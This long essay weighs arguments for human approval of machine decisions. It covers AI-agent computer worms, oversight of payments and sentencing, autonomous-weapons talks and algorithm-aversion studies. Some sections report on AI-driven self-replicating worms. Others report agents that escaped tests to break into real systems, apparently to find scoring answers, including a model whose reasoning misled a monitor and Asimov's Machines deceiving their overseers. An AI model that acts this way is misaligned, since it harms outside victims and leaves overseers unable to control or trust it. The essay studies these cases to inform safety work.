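*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that used a language model anyone can download. The model runs on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that most AI models need. The worm examined each machine it could reach, generated an attack for it, and copied itself there if the attack succeeded. When it captured a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the language model too, and copies on weaker machines then sent their queries to that machine.

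The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave the machines common vulnerabilities found in real company networks. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without guiding the worm. On average, it gained extensive control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. The worm also read published warnings about three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended, and exploited all three.

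This weakens a common defence, which is to buy different systems so that they don't all fail together. The test network was already mixed, and the worm still compromised most of it. The worm also ran on stolen computing power instead of an AI company's service, so no AI company could cut it off.

But the 62% is not an estimate for a real company. Every machine had at least one vulnerability, and The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* reports that the network had no antivirus software or firewall. This lack of protection favours the worm. The researchers also deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, which probably favours the defenders, since real attackers would try to hide.

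GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts on how much damage such worms could do. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available. The survey was small, and the experts were very uncertain.

### Models on $55 television boxes

Guan and colleagues' worm needed at least one fairly powerful machine. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic looked at whether an AI worm could work with only cheap household devices. They tested parts of the process separately.

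Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the tests. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware, some of them far more powerful than a household gadget. In another, the researchers linked 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, which is about 17 minutes for a page of 400 tokens.

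The copying test used eight simulated Android devices with a connection deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, a freely available model with 744 billion parameters, installed a much smaller model on all eight devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because it was far too large for the devices. None of the other freely available models tested could complete the copying without GLM-5.2's help, so the test did not show a small model replicating by itself.

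Zhou and Freeman based their estimate of how far a working version might spread on Kimwolf, a recent botnet of hijacked TV boxes that had more than two million devices at its peak. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined output roughly equal to that of 40 H100 data-centre chips. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers called the estimate rough because it rests on one kind of gadget and one past botnet.

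Setting up the smaller model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours at the measured speed, while ordinary malware can start within seconds. Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent would therefore need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, but each new copy could share the work. If the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one would become two million in about nine weeks. By the same reasoning as in the epidemic model, the worm would die out if owners cleaned their devices within four days on average, but few people check their TV box for malware.

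Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at the same rate. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have guessed summer 2027. Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the test's break-in step was trivial and the result was "not full propagation". Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that he detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

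In a test by the safety group Palisade Research, some larger models, when instructed to, broke into another computer and copied themselves there in full, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, objected that the test computers were unusually easy targets and that a company would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network at every break-in.

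The bank cannot stop worms like these by requiring clerks to approve what its own agents do, because the worms belong to someone else. Bailey recommends patches, good passwords and isolation instead. Approval matters only once a worm reaches a machine that can do something valuable.

### Agents that broke out during tests

In two sets of incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without anyone having hijacked the agents. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ETV Bharat says they were apparently looking for the test's answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. By METR's count, about 700 of some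 1,200 agents joined in, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. The agents acted autonomously, whatever supervision OpenAI had planned, because nobody stopped them in time. The number of agents involved also supports the claim that similar systems can fail together, even without malware.

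Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It has since found a fourth, from January. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. Anthropic reports that one model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copying user data and deleting records. A third stopped when it recognised its target was real, but usually continued when researchers reran parts of the episode.

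Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models did not have to break out, whereas OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. Both companies had switched off safeguards they use in public versions, so the incidents do not show how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had time to intervene. Instead, Anthropic discovered the incidents by searching records. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January incident, and a later search covered 481 million.

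Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is probably right, and isolating them would have been much easier than having a person approve every step. But OpenAI's case shows that isolation also depends on software, which may have vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore wants its models to behave well even when isolation fails. In a simulation of the malicious package incident, the model that caused it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

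### When the supervisor sees what the intruder wants

Approval protects the bank only if the clerk can see what she is approving. An intruder who controls the payments program may also control her screen. If so, he can show her a £900 payment to a stationery supplier while the program prepares to send £900,000 somewhere else. She almost certainly won't catch it, however careful she is. Stuxnet hid its sabotage at Natanz in a similar way, by sending the operators normal readings.

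Thieves used a similar method against Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. They sent 35 payment orders, worth nearly $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank held an account. Their malware interfered with the printed records that would have alerted the central bank's staff. The New York Fed held back 30 of the orders, but the other five, worth $101 million, went through. Another bank queried a recipient's misspelt name on one of those five, which helped recover $20 million.

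The theft therefore supports both sides. The people nearest the compromised computers could not see what was happening, but people and checks elsewhere saved most of the money. Defenders of approval can reply that the supervisor should get her information from a source the machine cannot change. For example, a small device with its own screen can show the true recipient and amount, or the clerk can phone the customer on a number the bank already has.

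An AI agent can also mislead a supervisor who sees the correct records. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards. The monitor would have missed the malicious package incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated and the monitor accepted this. A person reading the same reasoning might have missed it too. A supervisor who checks what the agent did, such as where it published the package, is harder to mislead than one who relies on the agent's explanation.

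### Limits that work without anyone watching

Requiring approval also protects a bank by slowing payments down. In the earlier example, an intruder falsified 1,000 payments in an hour and the clerk had time to check only 20. If each payment is £50,000 and needs her approval, at most £1 million of the £50 million can leave in that hour. The bank loses £100,000 if she catches 90% of the false payments she checks, and the full £1 million if the intruder has falsified her screen and she catches none.

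So even a clerk who catches nothing saves the bank £49 million in that hour, as long as tiredness or pressure doesn't make her approve faster. But a separate computer that lets out no more than £1 million an hour could give the same protection, and it wouldn't be affected by tiredness or by false information on a screen.

Defenders of human approval can object that such a limit applies equally to wages and theft. Someone has to raise it on payday, and an intruder who stays below it can steal £1 million every hour until someone notices. In this example, a clerk with reliable information does ten times better. The limit and the clerk work best together, because she can then spend her time on large or unusual payments.

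Consent in advance is also less necessary when an action can be reversed. If a program can only hold payments, a clerk can release them later. A delay before money leaves gives the clerk a chance to cancel a fraudulent payment, though British banks may delay only suspicious ones. The supervisor's job changes but is still necessary, because someone has to discover the problem in time.

### Defence at machine speed

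Some attacks spread too fast for a human supervisor to respond in time. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable computers within ten minutes. If a technician had needed to approve each disconnection, even the first approval would have come too late.

AI also speeds up attacks that people used to carry out themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which attackers used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. APN's *"Антропик" сообщила о массовой кибершпионской кампании, где 80-90% действий выполнял ИИ*, a Russian news article, reports that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, at times making several requests a second, while people stepped in at only a few critical points. Defenders who need a person's consent for every response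 will usually be slower than attackers who act without it.

Anthropic's remedy for its incidents includes monitors that immediately block an agent's action. In its tests, these monitors reliably caught the behaviour that had caused the incidents, including the case that the monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed.

But a machine that can block things is also acting. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software, which customers had given deep access to their computers so that it could stop attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

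Supporters of supervision can accept a machine that responds to attacks without waiting for approval if its powers are narrow. A bank might let a program hold payments or disconnect a computer immediately, but require a clerk's consent to release the money or reconnect the computer. This works well where a delay does little harm, but less well in a hospital, where disconnecting a computer could endanger a patient. An attacker who learns what triggers the holds can also use them to block legitimate payments, so the bank still needs someone on duty who can lift the holds.

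## Arguments that some decisions should not be left to machines

Better software and safer networks could remove the first two reasons for supervision, but they would not satisfy people who believe that some decisions should not be left to machines.

A test case helps separate this view from doubts about reliability. Suppose a machine sentences convicted offenders. Lawyers, victims and former prisoners have agreed on several measures of bad sentencing, such as how often similar offenders receive different sentences, how often an appeal court finds a sentence too harsh or too lenient, and how often people commit new crimes after release. The machine does better than any judge in the country on every measure.

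Someone who accepts these results and has no further measure to propose, but still wants a human judge to pass sentence, is objecting in principle. Someone who doubts that the results will last is instead worried about reliability, and more testing might reassure her. Someone who complains that the measures leave out mercy wants a better measure, and might accept the machine if it also did well on that one.

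No such machine exists, and people disagree about what a correct sentence would be. But the case still shows which objections would remain however much the technology improved. The four main arguments for keeping the judge concern judgement, responsibility, respect and self-government.

### Judgement and a human life

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became known in the 1960s for ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He noticed how readily people attributed human qualities to it. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, whose argument about the proper limits of computers runs roughly as follows:

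1. Some decisions, such as how to treat a troubled patient, need judgement that people acquire by living a human life.
2. A computer learns about the world in a different way, so its intelligence will always be alien to part of human affairs.
3. Computers should therefore not make those decisions, however intelligent they become.

John McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and interpreted it as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied making this claim and quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. His argument does not depend on computers having limited intelligence, so fifty years of progress in AI have not refuted it.

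*Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's short summary of the book, deciding is a computation that someone could program, while choosing requires judgement, which can include emotion. A judge decides, in this sense, when she looks up the maximum sentence for burglary, and chooses when she considers how far a burglar's remorse should reduce the sentence.

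The obvious objection is that having lived a human life cannot be necessary, because the machine in the test case gets better results without it. McCarthy made a similar point about psychotherapy. By Weizenbaum's account, he could not see what was wrong with a machine providing it if the patients got better. Human judges also lack much of the relevant experience, since many have never been poor, addicted or in prison.

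Weizenbaum worried that therapy from a computer could do harm even if it worked. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cured" some mental disorders, and asked what the cure had done to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that people who received therapy from a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, as he believed many surgeons eventually see their patients and themselves.

This reply changes the argument. The objection is now that having a machine do the job harms the people it deals with, rather than that the machine lacks the judgement to do it. Weizenbaum presented this harm as a belief and a fear, without evidence. It could be real, and psychologists could look for it in people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. If they found no such harm, his case against the sentencing machine would have to rest on a different argument, about what a court owes the offender.

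Weizenbaum also tried to say more generally which research computer scientists should refuse to do. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, summarises his two criteria as work that ought to disgust any civilised person and work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. Weizenbaum's example of the second was automatic speech recognition. Downes finds this part of the argument weaker than the general claim that science needs moral limits, and in hindsight he is right. Speech recognition makes recorded conversations easy to search, as Weizenbaum warned it would, but it also lets people who cannot type use a computer. Almost every important technology has irreversible effects that its inventors did not foresee, so a rule against such effects would forbid far too much.

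### Who answers for the harm

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. People normally hold the maker or the operator responsible for what a machine does, because one of them could have known what it would do and prevented it. But a machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias argued that if neither of them could have predicted a harmful act, it is unfair to blame either the maker or the operator.

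Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that its behaviour was unpredictable. The officer who sent it out gave no such order and could not control its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow's argument can be set out like this:

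1. An army may kill only if someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody can foresee or control whom a sufficiently autonomous weapon will attack.
4. An army should therefore not use such a weapon.

Critics reply that whoever deploys the machine is responsible for what it does. The owner of a dangerous dog may have to pay for a bite she could not have predicted, because she chose to keep the dog. Likewise, an officer who knows that a weapon picks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks can foresee that some attacks will go wrong, even if he cannot foresee which ones. If he has no idea how often it goes wrong, he is reckless to use it at all and deserves blame for doing so.

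Defenders of the gap can answer that paying for harm differs from deserving blame for it. A company can compensate a family for a death even if none of its staff did anything wrong. If the officer had good reason to expect no errors and took every precaution, punishing him would make him a scapegoat. But then the death looks like an accident, and people already accept that some accidents have no culprit, as when a well-maintained brake fails. Sparrow's supporters therefore have to argue that a machine's selection of a victim is more like a choice than like a brake failure, and that someone must answer for every such choice.

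The responsibility gap is therefore real but narrower than it first appears, because it covers harm that nobody had reason to expect, and the law can still make someone pay compensation for that harm. It is narrower still in the case of the sentencing machine, because human judges also have limited responsibility. Many countries protect judges from lawsuits over their rulings, and an offender who receives an unjust sentence can usually appeal, but usually nobody is held to blame. A parliament that introduced the sentencing machine could also allow appeals and answer to voters for the results.

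The argument does support a rule that nobody may deploy such a machine unless a named person or organisation accepts responsibility for it in advance. That rule does not require anyone to approve each decision. Requiring a person to sign each sentence may even make matters worse if she has no realistic chance of spotting an error, since everyone else can then blame her.

### What a court owes the person it sentences

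According to the argument from respect, a court owes a defendant a decision by someone who can grasp what the sentence means to him. A ten-year sentence may mean that a man misses his daughter's childhood. A machine can record that he has a daughter and reduce the sentence accordingly, but it cannot grasp what he will lose. On this view, even a correct sentence from a machine would wrong him.

In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum wrote that people dehumanise an individual whenever they treat him as less than a whole person. He accepted that a surgeon needs some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, but thought she should still keep seeing the patient as a person. So respect, as he understood it, allows for a good deal of detachment.

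A critic can point out that people often make grave decisions without understanding what those decisions mean to any particular person. Legislators who set a fixed penalty choose the sentence before the offender has committed the crime. Artillery crews fire at people they never see. If respect required someone to consider each person individually, much of ordinary government and nearly all modern warfare would be disrespectful.

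Some defenders will accept this and object to fixed penalties for the same reason. Their position is consistent, but it means the fault lies in deciding without attention to the person, which a hurried judge can do as easily as a machine. The argument also assumes that no machine could ever grasp what a loss means. Nobody has shown this, although there is no good evidence that present machines can grasp it.

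The offender may also disagree about what respect requires. Suppose the judge would give him eight years and the machine six. If he asks for the machine, a court that insists on the judge makes him serve two extra years so that someone can understand him. It is hard to see how that respects him. The court could let offenders choose, since people can usually waive what others owe them. But the claim to have someone answer for the courts belongs to the public, so an offender can't waive it.

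Where the argument succeeds, a person must do more than sign off on the machine's decision. A judge who hears the offender, considers the machine's proposed sentence and is free to change it gives him the attention he is due. Approving forty sentences in a morning doesn't give each offender that attention, even though both arrangements count as action with approval. Such attention takes time and effort, so it makes sense only for decisions that matter a great deal to someone. People don't expect a bank to give it to a customer whose £30 payment arrives an hour late.

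### Whether a society can take decisions back

The argument from self-government concerns what happens to everyone else after years of delegation:

1. A society governs itself only if it can take back the decisions it has delegated.
2. If it leaves a kind of decision to machines for long enough, it loses the people and institutions that could make that decision without them.
3. It should therefore keep important decisions in human hands.

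If a machine took over criminal sentencing, then thirty years later nobody under fifty-five would have sentenced anyone. Parliament could still vote to abolish the machine, but it would have no judges with recent experience to replace it, and its members might not know whether the sentences they wanted to change were good.

Novelists have long explored this worry, and although their stories are not evidence that it will come true, they help to show what it consists of. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. A scholar had warned that machines were evolving faster than people, and that people already depended on machines so heavily that they would die out within weeks without them. The inhabitants had argued for years over whether to spare a device for pressing laundry. Butler's satire illustrates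 that a ban has to draw a line somewhere, and that giving machines up becomes harder the longer a society waits.

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is a closer test case because its machines do their job well. Four of them, called the Machines, manage the world economy and bring peace and plenty. When they start making small errors, the politician Stephen Byerley suspects that their human opponents are sabotaging them. The robot expert Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, secretly damaging their opponents' careers and companies so that they can keep looking after humanity. People still hold every office, but they cannot take back decisions they don't know the Machines are making. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin replies that economic and natural forces had always controlled humanity's future, and that the Machines at least do it kindly.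 Readers who side with Byerley value self-government for its own sake, since the story gives them no other reason to object.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place long after a revolt that led to a religious ban on making "a machine in the likeness of a human mind". A character explains that people had once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. The ban did not bring self-government. An emperor and noble families rule, with help from people trained to calculate like computers.

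The strongest objection to the argument is that a society can delegate decisions without losing the ability to take them back. Many parliaments leave interest rates to central banks but could change the law at any time. To preserve that ability, a country with a sentencing machine could have judges decide one case in twenty without it. Suppose the courts pass 10,000 sentences a year, and judges get 10% of them wrong while the machine gets 2% wrong. Leaving 500 cases to judges would then cause 40 more wrong sentences a year than using the machine for every case, while leaving every case to judges would cause 800 more.

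Defenders can reply that a central bank consists of people whose reasoning others can follow and whom parliament can replace, and that a society may lose the will to intervene long before it loses the ability. Both points are fair, but they support keeping judges practised, publishing the machine's reasons, and limiting who controls it, none of which requires a person to approve every criminal sentence.

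### The case against fully autonomous agents

Writers on AI agents often argue from premises about risk to conclusions that sound like principles. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort agents into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that developers have written. At the third, it chooses tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, which they call full autonomy, it writes and runs new code.

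The scale measures what the model controls, not whether anyone can stop it, so an agent at the top can still need a programmer's approval before running its code. Agents that write and run code have become common since the paper appeared. The rewriting of Bun is one example.

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news articles, and examined how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Most of what they found concerns risk. Errors accumulate over many steps. An agent with access to someone's bank account could empty it, and anyone who hijacks an agent gains its access. Their closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and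 found the mistake. None of these arguments would apply to a machine that was reliable and secure enough.

Other parts of the paper come closer to an argument from principle. Mitchell and colleagues say that humans should always keep some control, even over a future AI with general intelligence, but they justify this by the same foreseeable harms. They also note that AI agents are not known to have the kind of beliefs or desires that philosophers usually require for real agency, and they use this to deny that machine agency has value of its own that might offset the risks. This point would better support the argument from respect, because something without any mental life cannot grasp what a sentence means. Their worry that agents will take people's jobs would also remain if the agents were perfectly reliable, but it concerns who gains and who loses rather than who may decide.

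"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit. This fits poorly with its own analysis, which finds that agents may become more helpful and efficient as their autonomy increases.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) oppose AI that can set its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They group their twelve arguments under existential threat, misaligned values and other risks, although their refusal to name a date after which their objection would lapse makes it sound like a principle. Someone persuaded by either paper would still need a separate reason to reject the sentencing machine.

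### Brooks's challenge

Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor and former Pentagon official, suggested that the moral argument could instead favor machines. In a talk quoted in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, she said that people have a horrible record of deciding who should live and who should die, and that computers could easily turn out to be much better. The real question would then be whether people can "ethically and lawfully not let the autonomous machines do that".

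Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers wrongly kill one civilian in each of 100 strikes out of every 10,000, and a machine does so in only one. Keeping the decision with soldiers would then mean 99 more deaths per 10,000 strikes. Someone who objects in principle to letting the machine decide has to say whether the principle justifies those deaths. She can say that it does, whatever the number, but the people killed have not agreed to die for it. She can also treat human judgement as one value among others, but then the lives saved by a good enough machine would eventually outweigh it.

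The same Oxford article replies that there is a limit to how bad a sensible person's mistakes are, while a machine that is right 99.99% of the time may go wrong in the remaining cases in ways that nobody expected. In the example, the machine's single error would have to kill more than 100 people to make it worse than the soldiers, which a weapon could do. But this argument concerns expected loss, so it doesn't support people who would object even if the machine's errors were small.

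Brooks's challenge has two weaknesses. She said only that machines could turn out to be better, and it is very hard to test a weapon under the conditions of a real war. A 2022 article by Riesen defends autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues similarly object that he does not explain whose laws these are or how anyone would check that the weapons reliably obey them.

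The comparison also assumes that an army would carry out the same strikes either way. If a machine halved the error rate but made strikes so cheap and safe for the army that it carried out three times as many, wrongful deaths would rise from 100 to 150.

Armies could save some of the lives that concern Brooks without letting a machine decide to kill. A soldier could decide whether to strike, with a machine allowed only to block strikes it identified as unlawful. If it blocked 90 of the 100 wrongful strikes, it would save 90 lives. Similarly, the sentencing machine could be allowed to shorten a judge's sentence but not to lengthen it. These limits would not satisfy everyone, since soldiers may die if a machine blocks a lawful strike, and a machine that shortens a sentence still makes part of the decision. But there are options between handing over the whole decision and refusing any help.

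### The weapons talks of 2026

Governments are arguing about these questions in negotiations over autonomous weapons. Anews, a Turkish news site, explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will hit.

It is unclear how far armies already use autonomous weapons against people. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans. Activists believe that drones that can choose and strike targets by themselves have already been used to some extent in war zones. Public information often does not show what part a person played in a particular attack.

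The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of both risk and principle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), it says that people can predict the path of a bullet but not the behavior of an autonomous weapon, and that nobody should ever hand life-and-death decisions to machines. In August, the ICRC joined the UN in calling the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line".

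The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest. The first ban would stop applying to a weapon that became predictable enough, but the ban on targeting people would cover even a perfectly predictable weapon, so it resembles an objection to the sentencing machine. The ICRC also has legal grounds for caution, because the laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

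The United States prefers something closer to guidelines than a binding treaty, and argues that the existing laws of war provide a framework. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. All sides agree that those laws apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether the laws are enough. If a machine obeyed the laws better than soldiers do, the American argument would give no further reason to forbid it, but the ICRC would still object if the machine targeted people.

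The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules. Most countries wanted a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. An all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

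The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". The experts are due to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, and it may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

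Even a binding text might leave the question of principle open. In March, ThePrint, an Indian news site, described a draft that called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". One government could read this as requiring a person to approve each strike, and another as requiring only that a commander choose the area and hours in which a weapon may attack. Under the second reading, the weapon could still select its victims with nobody able to stop it.

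Campaigners have suggested moving the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia could stay out.

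## When people reject machine judgement and when they prefer it

Scholars, campaigners and governments make most of the arguments that some decisions should not be left to machines. The third reason for supervision also rests on the claim that the general public distrusts machine judgement even when no principle is at stake. Such distrust would be puzzling, because psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple formulas are often more accurate than expert judgement.

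### Formulas against experts

To predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, a parole board can read his file, interview him and form an opinion. A statistician can instead take a few facts, such as his age and earlier convictions, weight each one to best fit the records of past prisoners, and add them up. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared these two methods in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed 20 studies, on subjects from academic performance to parole violations, and the formulas did better, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion*.

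In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions of people's health or behaviour with predictions made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in nearly half of the studies, the experts were clearly better in only eight, and the two were roughly equal in the rest. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. An expert who sees the same file twice may give different answers, depending on how tired she is or which case she saw before it, but a formula always gives the same answer.

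In most of the eight exceptions, the experts had information that the formula lacked. Meehl had foreseen such cases. A formula may correctly predict every week that a professor will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

Medical diagnosis is a larger exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that simple diagnostic rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. Usually one method missed fewer sick patients and the other raised fewer false alarms, so which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss an illness than to test a healthy person. Grove's result is therefore a good reason to expect a tested formula to do at least as well as an expert, but the formula may still do worse on a particular task.

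### After the machine makes a mistake

Psychologists call it *algorithm aversion* when people choose a human's judgement over a machine's even though they know the machine's is at least as accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that it begins when people see the machine make a mistake.

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They read the applications of real former students, including test scores and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how both they and the model had done. A second group saw only the model's results, a third saw only their own, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would earn them money in ten further rounds.

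In the practice forecasts, the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it much less often than people who had not. About two thirds of those who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform them, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results. Seeing their own larger errors did not noticeably discourage people from using their own forecasts. The average participant would have earned $1.78 with the model and $1.38 without it.

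The pattern held when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also held when they chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. But in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, the effect among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

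Lost confidence does not fully explain why participants rejected the model. After seeing it perform, they were on average about as confident in it as in the human forecasts, but most still chose the human ones.

### A small say in the result

Participants in these experiments had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) tested what happens when people can change the forecasts.

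In one experiment, researchers asked 288 people to forecast school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

A further experiment with 816 people varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. Among those who could not adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% among those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 and 68% for 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles makes little difference when the model misses by 17.5, and people with that limit used only about two thirds of it. Their results still improved because more of them relied on the model.

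Giving people more power to change a model's forecasts can undo that benefit. In the airline task, participants who could replace half of the forecasts with any figure they liked chose the model just as readily as those who could make small changes, but they finished no more accurate than people who could change nothing. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other ways researchers have developed to give people a say, such as letting them choose how the algorithm is trained.

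Given this result, an organisation can make a machine acceptable by adding a human step, and that step may do some good. But people seem to care much more about having a say than about how much their say changes the outcome. A bank could satisfy its staff with an approval button that gives them almost no control, and their satisfaction would not be evidence that the machine was safe.

### The same advice under two labels

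Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a preference for machines in *Algorithm appreciation*. They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm simply averaged those guesses.

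The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Scores range from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. A participant whose first guess was 140 pounds would move to about 150 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 147 on the same advice from people. Participants also gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26).

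Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 academic researchers and offered a prize for predicting its outcome. On average, the researchers predicted that people would prefer human advice, evidently overestimating the participants' resistance to algorithms.

However, "appreciation" overstates how much these participants relied on the algorithm. In a later test, the algorithm's advice combined the guesses of 314 people, so a participant who wanted to be accurate should have given up her own guess almost entirely. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.34, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely.

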